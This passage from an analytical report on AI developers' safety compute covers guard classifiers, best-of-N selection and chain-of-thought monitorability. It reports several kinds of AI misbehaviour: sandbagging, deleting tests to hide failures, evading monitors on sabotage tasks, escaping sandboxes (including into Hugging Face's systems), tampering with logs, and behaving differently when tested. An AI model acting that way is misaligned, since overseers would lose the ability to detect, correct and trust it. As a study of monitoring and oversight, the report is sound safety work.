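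When handling one request at a time, ARBITER took 9.8 seconds per request and LR-Guard took 0.5, making LR-Guard 19.4 times as fast. With 50 requests at once, it was only 10.9 times as fast, since a busy chip can generate text for many users in parallel. A large service would probably see a speedup closer to 10.9 times. LR-Guard had the higher F1 score in six of nine combinations of training and test data, and the two models were never more than 1.5 points apart.

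To test whether the 32 tokens affected LR-Guard's verdict, the researchers replaced the internal numbers at those positions with numbers from another request. When the two requests had opposite correct labels, this generally made LR-Guard less confident in the right answer, which is good evidence that it uses the tokens.

A developer can also have LR-Guard explain a decision in writing when someone wants to review it. But LR-Guard writes the explanation after deciding, and it learned to write explanations by imitating ARBITER, so the explanation may be convincing without describing how LR-Guard reached its decision.

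Other teams report similar savings. The checker in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) matched the F1 score of one that writes out its reasoning, while running 12.9 times as fast. *RealGuard* (2026) reports speedups of 12.6 to 15.7 times. Part of this success may reflect the tests used. If written reasoning adds little on standard tests, as Na's experiment suggests, a checker loses little by leaving it out. Policies with interacting rules, where more reasoning helped GPT-5.5, would be a harder test.

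### What cheaper checks mean for the budget

New attacks on Constitutional Classifiers forced Anthropic to adopt a checker that used 50% more computation, as one would expect from the argument for growing safety budgets. Better engineering then cut that checker's computation by a factor of about 40. The overhead fell within about a year even though Anthropic's models became more capable, so capability growth doesn't by itself mean that every kind of check needs a rising share of computation.

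Savings this large will be hard to repeat for the same check. The first stage now adds almost no computation, and if the whole system adds about 1%, removing the system would save only that 1%. The check covers a narrow set of subjects, mainly weapons that could cause mass casualties, so a developer could use the saved computation to cover more. Twenty separate checks at 1% each would add 20%, close to what one check added in early 2025.

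For other work, no low-compute check is good enough yet. *SafePro* (2026) tested checkers on unsafe tasks for AI agents in professions such as finance, real estate and government. On average, gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of them and Qwen3Guard detected 10.9%. Existing checks are becoming more efficient, which weakens the claim that they will need more and more compute. But more compute is still needed for work where checkers miss about half of the dangerous cases.

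### Choosing among many answers

Checkers that use little computation also make it practical to generate several answers and have a checker choose the safest, a method called best-of-*N*, where *N* is the number of answers. If 20% of a model's answers to a request are unsafe, the chance that five independent answers are all unsafe is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so with a perfect checker the user would almost always get a safe answer. Generating four extra answers for safety is an overhead of at least 400%, so a developer would probably do this only for risky requests.

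Real checkers make mistakes. Choosing the answer with the highest safety score favours safe answers, but also unsafe ones that the checker badly overrates. The more answers the system generates, the more likely they are to include an overrated one.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common version with two models. A safety filter removes answers it classifies as unsafe, and a scoring model then picks the remaining answer it rates most useful. They call it safety hacking when the chosen answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

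Suppose one answer in 100 is unsafe, gets past the filter, and scores higher than any safe answer could. The system will choose such an answer whenever it generates one, so the probability of an unsafe result is

1 − 0.99^*N*

This probability is 1% for one answer, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The filter's error rate stays the same, but the extra computation makes a rare mistake almost certain. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how small the two models' average errors are. The outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe answers are more likely to get the very highest scores.

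They also tested the effect with real models. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful or manipulated prompts, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a scoring model called Beaver chose among the rest. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe. The rate of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256. When another scoring model, Skywork, replaced Beaver, with the same answers and filter, the extra computation lowered the rate to 6.8%.

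One remedy is to choose among the filtered answers partly at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. This limits how much the selection can magnify the filter's mistakes, but doesn't remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter. With Skywork and 256 answers, 8.7% of the choices made this way were unsafe, compared with 6.8% when always taking the top answer. A developer would need to measure how the rate of unsafe choices changes with the number of answers for its own filter and scoring model before generating more.

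## Does more reasoning make AI agents easier to monitor?

An AI agent's monitor often has to work out why the agent did something. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes one of them. The agent may have deleted the test because it was out of date, or to hide a failure to fix the program. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but the agent's chain of thought may show which explanation is right.

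In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way could be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions about building models might affect it.

Some misbehaviour involves no suspicious action. In what researchers call sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a test by giving wrong answers that look like honest mistakes. A monitor that reads only a model's answers can also miss what influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open reasoning models that had received misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither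 the chain of thought nor the answer mentioned that influence.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions whether it is misbehaving. The evidence must be there, and the monitor must understand it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is how fully the chain of thought represents the model's actual computation. If a model doing long multiplication doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4, its chain of thought is not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it.

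The evaluations that OpenAI developed for this purpose fall into three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect its effect on the model's behaviour.
- Process evaluations test whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, for example on competition mathematics.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can identify a property of the result, for example when a coding task is impossible to complete honestly.

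OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean2, which in its basic form is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Intervention evaluations also need to run the model without the hint, because a model that sees the hint may give the hinted answer without using it. Suppose a model gives that answer in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint and 24 of 30 with it. The hint has raised the rate from 20% to 80%, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the hinted answers (60 divided by 80). Evaluators shouldn't expect a monitor to find signs of the hint in the rest.

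Small samples can make this measure misleading. In one of OpenAI's training runs, monitorability on the sandbagging test seemed to fall. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the monitor was losing points for missing ordinary mistakes. They now use 18 of each set of 30 attempts to decide whether an effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score. With this correction, the later part of the run has too few valid cases to report.

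How often a monitor catches bad behaviour also depends on how researchers elicit it. A model instructed to misbehave tends to mention the instruction in its chain of thought, even when it is also told to conceal its reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested seven reasoning models with explicit instructions and with the same influence delivered implicitly. The monitor's detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower with implicit influence in two of four settings, and 11 points lower in a third. Tests that rely on explicit instructions may therefore overstate how much a monitor would catch in practice.

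### The limit on what a monitor can learn

A monitor can fail because it reasons badly or because the text doesn't contain the evidence. More computation can correct only the first problem. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes the distinction precise by defining an ideal monitor. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought, *O* the model's output, and *Y* the property to detect, such as cheating. The ideal monitor knows how likely each output is after that prompt and chain, and calculates

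P(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = the average of P(*Y* | *X*, *O*) over those outputs

The value of reading the chain is the ideal monitor's accuracy minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt.

Suppose an agent attempts the same task 1,000 times and cheats in 300 of them. A monitor that sees only the prompt does best by always predicting honesty, and is right 70% of the time. If the chain of thought reveals 250 of the 300 cases, an ideal monitor is right 95% of the time, a gain of 25 points. If it reveals only 50, the gain is 5 points. A real monitor that reads the same text can approach these accuracies by reasoning longer, but can't exceed them.

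### Paying for visible reasoning

A developer can raise this limit by having the agent write down more of its reasoning. On a hard task, a model may need written intermediate steps to succeed, and the monitor can read those steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra solved mathematics problems while working on something else. A monitor that read its chains of thought and actions, looking for irrelevant mathematics, detected the side problems every time.

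Longer reasoning also seems harder for a model to shape. Researchers measure this with controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what to write or leave out in its chain of thought. Low controllability is good for monitoring. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI study from March 2026 found that controllability fell as chains became longer and tasks became harder.

This gives developers a choice between two kinds of agent. A smaller model that reasons for a long time can sometimes match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its longer chain of thought is easier to monitor. The price is more inference-time compute for the same ability, which OpenAI researchers call a monitorability tax. If each model's compute is its number of tokens times its compute per token, then

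monitorability tax = (small model's compute / large model's compute) − 1

The next table shows an invented example in which both models do the task equally well.

| | Large model, low effort | Small model, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Compute units per token | 10 | 3 |
| Agent's compute | 20,000 | 36,000 |
| Monitor's compute, at 1 unit per token | 2,000 | 12,000 |
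| Total | 22,000 | 48,000 |

The tax is 80%, because the small model writes six times as many tokens but uses only 70% less compute on each. The monitor also has more to read, and when its compute is included, the total more than doubles. If the small model used 1 unit per token, it would need 12,000 units and there would be no tax.

The tax is easy to overlook in a safety budget. A developer that chose the small model for safety and counted only its monitor would report an overhead of 33% (12,000 divided by 36,000). But that choice also added 16,000 units to the agent's own compute. The true overhead is the sum of the two, 28,000 units, divided by the 20,000 the large model would have needed, or 140%.

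This option is available only if a smaller model can do the work. It is not available for tasks at the limit of what the best model can do, and these may be the tasks that most need monitoring.

The alternative is to spend the extra compute on the monitor. The monitor can reason for longer about the same record, which helps if it has overlooked something. It can also ask the agent follow-up questions and read the reasoning the agent writes in response. This can produce new evidence, so it may help even when the original record contained too little. However, an agent that left something out the first time may do so again.

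### Better models write less of it down

All of this depends on agents needing to write their reasoning down, and they increasingly don't need to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how monitorability depends on the way developers build and train a model. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how controllable its chain of thought is.

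Models performed better without written reasoning when the base models they came from had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training, so developers can't easily avoid this effect while they keep improving their models. Some changes to the network's design also improved performance without written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the forum writer draganover collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without a chain of thought.

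Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also increase controllability. This is less reassuring than what OpenAI reported in March, when it described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and found that one form of reinforcement learning cut controllability to less than a tenth. The effect evidently depends on the kind of training. In April, METR (2026) showed that developers can increase controllability without intending to defeat monitors. After it trained open models to follow instructions about their reasoning, the models followed such instructions better in separate tests.

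OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may still write out its reasoning. But the company concludes that the two measures together indicate that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

GPT-6 Astra fits this prediction. According to its system card, it followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and avoid detection, it succeeded, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text,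 so the danger may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning.

Shorter chains are only part of the difference between Astra and Sol. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack, Astra was harder to monitor for most output lengths, even when the monitor saw its actions as well as its reasoning.

Lower monitorability also makes it harder to know how well aligned a model is. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and its monitor flagged 80 of those cases. If Astra received 40 flags, it could have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 80 times if the monitor caught only half. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, but the number of flags alone can't distinguish better behaviour from weaker detection.

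### The UK institute's tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) examines the same trend across several developers' models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) had drawn on 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI might change. The AISI report compares those expectations with results from AISI's pre-release tests of new models.

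One test measured how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. AISI's earlier estimate for Astra was 30 minutes, and the system card warns that the model may have seen some of the problems in training. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, found a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had previously predicted that models would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

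AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their chains of thought. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

In a third test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version of the test, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to take part in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (45% of the remaining 36%). AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off, so the result measures ability rather than the released model's behavior.

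The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Its tests are also becoming harder to interpret, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. In one test, Mythos considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

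### More computation or other evidence

Extra monitoring compute may help less as models improve, depending on whether the evidence of misbehaviour has become fainter or has disappeared. Suppose a monitor caught 90% of an older model's misbehaviour and catches 70% of a newer one's, and that doubling its compute halves the misses an ideal monitor would avoid. If every missed case left evidence an ideal monitor would catch, doubling the compute would raise the catch rate by 5 percentage points for the older model and 15 for the newer one. If the newer model's missed cases left no evidence, its catch rate would stay at 70%.

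| | Evidence is fainter | Evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Caught now | 70% | 70% |
| Caught by an ideal monitor | 96% | 72% |
| Caught after doubling compute | 83% | 71% |

If the evidence is fainter, developers should spend more computation on monitoring, because a better monitor can catch much of what the old one no longer does. The results for difficult tasks support this. Astra's side problems in mathematics were always visible to a monitor that looked for them, and the most complex escapes from AISI's sandbox almost always raised an alarm. Even a small improvement in monitoring can justify the extra computation if each missed case now does much more harm.

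When a model's reasoning leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, the same compute would do more good elsewhere. Astra's undetected sandbagging suggests this, as do the influenced answers in which neither the chain nor the answer mentioned the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests that monitors may need to examine the network's internal activity to catch such cases. Simple probes can do this with very little compute, but their results must be accurate enough to act on.

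Logs and other records of an agent's actions also provide evidence. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in both logs and written reasoning. In one OpenAI case he cites, a monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. More monitoring compute would have saved at most a few minutes. Rein also warns that agents may learn to tamper with these records, so developers need to protect the systems that store and display them.

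Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method that made the behaviour of ordinary models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks, both from their chains of thought and from their internal activity. It also restored much of the monitorability that other training had damaged. The method avoids rewarding the model for satisfying a monitor, since that might teach it to fool the monitor. If the method works on the largest models, a developer could spend the computation once, during training, and make every later check more informative.

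A developer can test whether more compute will help its monitor catch enough misbehaviour by planting examples in realistic tasks and measuring the detection rate as compute increases. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats this rate as the most important measure, because a model's reasoning can look clear by every other standard while the monitor still misses misbehaviour. If the rate levels off below what the developer needs, giving the same monitor more compute won't be enough.

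## How much computation do developers spend on safety now?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for the compute they use on safety, but no two of their figures measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts | Measured against | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, up to 16% | Safety reasoning | "Total compute", not defined | Some launches before late October 2025 |
| OpenAI, roughly 20% | Monitoring of models that use tools | The inference compute being monitored | Estimate from August 2026 |
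| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety work | Compute for AI research and development | July 13–20, 2026 |
| Anthropic, roughly 1% | Classifiers, mainly for weapons | Compute for answering requests | Estimate for Claude Opus 4 traffic |

### OpenAI's launches in 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. It did not name the launches or say how long the share stayed that high. Since OpenAI was describing how it checks content in its products, "total compute" probably means the compute used to run the new product. If it included training and research, 16% would be a far larger amount.

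The figure is a maximum, and it comes from the period when OpenAI applies its strictest policies. Suppose a product used 16% of its compute for safety reasoning in its first month and 5% in each of the next eleven. If its total compute stayed the same each month, the average for the year would be about 6%.

### OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to expand its monitoring. In July, models it was testing for hacking skills got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On August 7, early tests of Astra, which was not involved in the breach, gave such strong results that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on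 its new AI safety monitoring*.

Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely its largest reinforcement learning runs and internal use of its most advanced models. The expanded system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it also covers all other inference with tools.

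OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers, followed by a human response. The layers are, in order, probes of the model's internal activity, a model that acts as reviewer, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation.

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, and added that the figure varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads. A cascade would tend to produce this variation, because a hacking test that sets off many alarms needs more investigation than a run of mathematics problems.

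This 20% overhead is measured against the inference being monitored, not against all of OpenAI's computers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* compares it to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, but even in a cluster that did nothing but monitored inference, monitoring would take a sixth of the compute. It would take a smaller share in reinforcement learning, because the model also needs compute to learn from its attempts, and that isn't inference. If writing the attempts took half of a run's compute, a 20% overhead would add 10% to the run.

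A spokesperson told The Register that the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. Customers may still notice it indirectly, because chips that run monitors can't also serve customers or train the next model. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it was monitoring.

### Why the two OpenAI figures look alike

OpenAI's figures for 2025 and 2026 are close in size but describe different work, so they don't show that it spent about the same on safety in both years. A 20% overhead is a 16.7% share of total computation, and a 16% share is a 19% overhead (16 divided by 84). The 16% was the most that OpenAI used in some launches to check content from products such as its video generator. The 20% is a typical overhead for monitoring models in internal training and testing. OpenAI may well be using computation for both.

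Spending can also grow a lot at the same overhead if a developer monitors more of its work. The table assumes a 20% overhead on all monitored work.

| Part of the company's work that it monitors | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

OpenAI's August expansion was partly a change of this kind. Nobody outside the company can calculate how much its spending rose without knowing how much work it monitored before and after the expansion.

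### Anthropic's research compute

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers track how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

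The 6% leaves out the compute that serves customers, and probably most of the checks on customers' requests, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's figures to show that Anthropic spends less. If research and development took about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, as Downing's estimate suggests, safety research would be about 4% of the total compute spending, or roughly $14 million a week at the average rate of spending in those months.

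A single week is also a short period to measure. Suppose safety work uses 6 out of 100 units of compute, and a training run using 40 units ends. Safety's share rises to 10%, although the amount of safety work hasn't changed.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a full account of an AI company's compute. In their invented company, 21% of compute serves customers, 4% runs classifiers that check for misuse, 64% goes to research and development that improves capabilities, 4% goes to other research and development, and 7% is idle. The company could describe its spending in several ways, all of them accurate:

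| What the company reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, as an overhead on serving customers | 4 / 21 | 19% |
| Classifiers, as a share of serving and checking | 4 / 25 | 16% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities, as a share of all research and development | 4 / 68 | 6% |
| Classifiers and that research, as a share of all compute | 8 / 100 | 8% |

The numbers are only illustrative, so their resemblance to the real disclosures is no evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic spends. But the example shows that figures as different as 6% and 19% could come from the same budget. Assumptions are also easy to mistake for disclosures. For example, the 5% for safety research in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is the starting assumption of an economic model, not a measurement of any company.

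### What counts as safety work

A company's percentage also depends on where it draws the line between safety and capability. OpenAI trained its models to remember instructions during long tasks, which kept them aligned for longer and presumably also made them more useful. A company could count that work as safety, capability, or some of each.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary of capability research too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than classify capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen likewise count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, if half of a company's reported safety research also made its models more capable, a reported 6% share of computation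 for safety would fall to 3%.

### Delay and engineering time

Compute figures leave out some of the largest sacrifices developers make for safety, such as delaying training. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

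Such delays may hardly change the total amount of compute in use. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the compute assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week after OpenAI restricted Astra on August 7. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the compute, and the total fell by only about 2%, so the main loss was slower progress on Astra.

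Some of the compute that went to Astra was arguably used for safety too. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. The 20% doesn't include this compute, which is separate from monitoring.

Compute figures also leave out engineers' time. OpenAI's staff had to isolate programs from one another, restrict network access and remove shared services that an agent might exploit, none of which needs much compute. Engineering can also replace compute, as it did when Anthropic made its weapons classifiers far more efficient. A company that pays engineers to improve a check will then report using less compute on safety than one that keeps running the old version.

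Anthropic's costs are no easier to compare. Days before OpenAI gave details of its pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to pause. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. A company that delays a product for safety may lose more than it spends on monitors, and that loss would not appear in the percentage of compute it devotes to safety.

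### Figures that outsiders could compare

All of these disclosures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or other large developers have published anything equivalent, and the two companies' figures are a poor guide to what the others spend.

Anthropic says compute is easier to verify than most other inputs to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), which makes it a promising thing to report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland mainly wants to make it possible to slow AI development, but the same reports would also let readers compare how much compute companies spend on safety.

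Dean and Larsen suggest that each company report every two weeks. The company would record every workload and the chip time it used, converted to a common unit because chips differ in speed. Entries for monitors would identify the work being checked, so an auditor could calculate the overhead for each kind of work as well as the share of the total. The company would also publish its likely error rate and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities.

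Even a good audit might not precisely measure the compute used for safety. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% when a company is trying to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the share their example company uses for misuse classifiers. An audit could then show that capability research took roughly two-thirds of the compute, but not whether the amount used for safety had doubled.

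Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measurements such as its compute allocation, and Amodei reports that evaluators have begun working inside the company. These evaluators could check the 6% against internal records and find out whether that week in July was typical.

### How much harm the spending prevented

The most important omission from all these figures is how much harm the spending prevented. To estimate that, a developer would need to know how many harmful actions its models or users would have carried out without the checks, how many of those the checks stopped, and how much damage each would have done. Two companies could both report an overhead of 20% even if one stopped 90% of serious attempts and the other stopped 30%.

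Using more compute on safety doesn't necessarily provide more protection. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers use far less compute than the first usable ones and appear to be at least as hard to get past. In the OpenAI incident where a run continued for hours after a monitor had flagged it, the monitor would have used about the same amount of compute if someone had stopped the run immediately.

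OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its internal traffic, and has people try to get past the monitors. Tests like these can measure what fraction of known kinds of misbehaviour a monitor catches. Estimating how often a model would attempt something serious in ordinary use is much harder, because a monitor that raises few alarms may be missing more attempts.

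## How large should a safety budget be, and where should it go?

A developer that knew how much harm its checks prevented could keep adding computation until the next unit would prevent less expected harm than it costs. Expected harm is the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, a $1 check that lowers the chance of a $1 million loss by one in 100,000 is worth running because it prevents $10 of expected harm. If running it again lowers the chance by only another one in 2 million, the second run prevents 50 cents of expected harm and isn't worth $1. Together the two runs prevent $10.50 of expected harm for $2, so a developer that looks only at the average return will run both and overspend.

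### How the budget grows with the stakes

When the stakes are higher, how much more to spend on safety depends on how quickly the returns shrink. The two cases below illustrate this and are not estimates for any real system.

In the first case, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining harm. If *s* is spending, *D* is the expected harm without any checks, and *k* measures how fast spending reduces it, the total cost is

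*s* + *D* × e^(−*ks*)

The total is lowest when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm, so that *kD* × e^(−*ks*) = 1. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = ln(*kD*) / *k*

Suppose each extra $1 million halves the remaining harm, which makes *k* about 0.69 per million dollars. If the expected harm without checks is $100 million, the best budget is $6.1 million. If that expected harm rises 100-fold, the best budget grows by 4.6/*k*, or $6.6 million, to about $12.8 million. The remaining harm is $1.4 million in both cases.

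In the other case, each doubling of the budget removes the same fraction of the harm. If *L* measures the stakes and *a* and *b* are constants, the total cost is

*s* + *aL* / *s*^*b*

and the best budget is

*s* = (*abL*)^(1/(1 + *b*))

When *b* is 1, each doubling of the safety budget halves the harm, and a 100-fold rise in the stakes multiplies the best budget by 10. A developer whose best budget was $6 million should now spend $60 million. The remaining harm also rises from $6 million to $60 million, because preventing more of it would cost more than it saved.

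A developer may be unwilling to accept that increase. If each doubling removes only a fifth of the harm, keeping expected harm constant when the stakes rise tenfold takes about 1,300 times the computation, as calculated earlier. The marginal rule requires only 5.7 times as much, but expected harm also grows 5.7-fold. Anyone who thinks the risk of a catastrophe should never rise needs a stricter rule, such as a fixed limit on the risk.

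Cybersecurity researchers have used the marginal rule for decades. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model, in which the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss for the two kinds of returns they considered. The first formula above gives the same limit, because the budget divided by the unprotected harm is ln(*kD*)/(*kD*), which can't exceed 1/e, or about 37%. In the example, this ratio is 6.1% at first and 0.13% after the stakes rise.

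However, Gordon and Loeb assumed that attackers don't respond to the defender's spending. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added an attacker who also decides how much to invest and found that a defender may sensibly spend up to the full potential loss. The 37% limit is therefore a better guide to accidents than to deliberate misuse.

If extra spending on a check prevents no harm, the best budget is zero in both cases, however high the stakes (*D* or *L*). Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That would justify spending 5% of GDP a year for two decades, but again only if the spending is effective. A check may still be useful when nobody has measured its return, but the developer then has a better case for measuring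 the return or restricting the system than for spending more on the check.

### When safety's share should rise

A safety budget can grow while its share of a developer's compute shrinks. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table shows how fast the stakes would have to rise for safety's share to stay the same if a developer's compute grew at that rate and prices didn't change.

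| Returns on safety spending | Best budget after stakes rise 100-fold | Yearly rise in stakes that keeps the share constant |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra $1 million halves the harm | 2.1 times as large | About 580-fold |
| Each doubling halves the harm | 10 times | 6.25-fold |
| Each doubling removes a fifth of the harm | 33 times | 3.4-fold |

The top row starts from the $6.1 million budget. In the middle row, the budget grows with the square root of the stakes, so the stakes must grow 6.25-fold (2.5 squared) for the budget to grow 2.5-fold. The required growth in stakes is higher for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose compute has grown faster than the world's, according to Epoch AI. It is lower if compute gets cheaper, because preventing the same harm then justifies more computation.

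These figures assume that the whole budget protects all the work at once, as research on a better monitor might. For checks on individual actions, having more actions doesn't change the share of compute spent on checking them, as explained earlier, so the comparison is between the stakes of each action and the compute it uses.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defending it. If θ is the AI's capability and λ measures the damage from a breach, the best defence per unit of deployment is

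√(λθ) − 1

or zero if λθ is 1 or less. Suppose λ is 4 and the firm's readiness to use AI, another quantity in the model, is also 4. When capability rises from 1 to 4, the best defence per unit rises from 1 to 3, and the firm halves its deployment from 2 units to 1. At a capability of 9, the benefits have caught up and the firm deploys 2 units again, each with 5 units of defence.

This formal argument for a rising overhead assumes that firms give more capable systems broader access to their data and tools. A firm that gives each system only the access its task requires can avoid much of the extra defence, so restricting access may be a better use of money than more monitoring.

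### Concentrating computation on critical tasks

The marginal rule also applies to each task separately. If every doubling of checking halves the harm, a task with 10,000 times the expected harm of an ordinary one should get 100 times as much checking. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends putting oversight where it improves results most, rather than where an agent is already competent. A dangerous task that an agent does reliably may therefore benefit less from checking than a moderately risky one it often gets wrong.

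Gooen's proposal, mentioned earlier, is to spend 100 times as much on the most critical 0.1% of actions. If an ordinary action costs one unit, the average cost becomes

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

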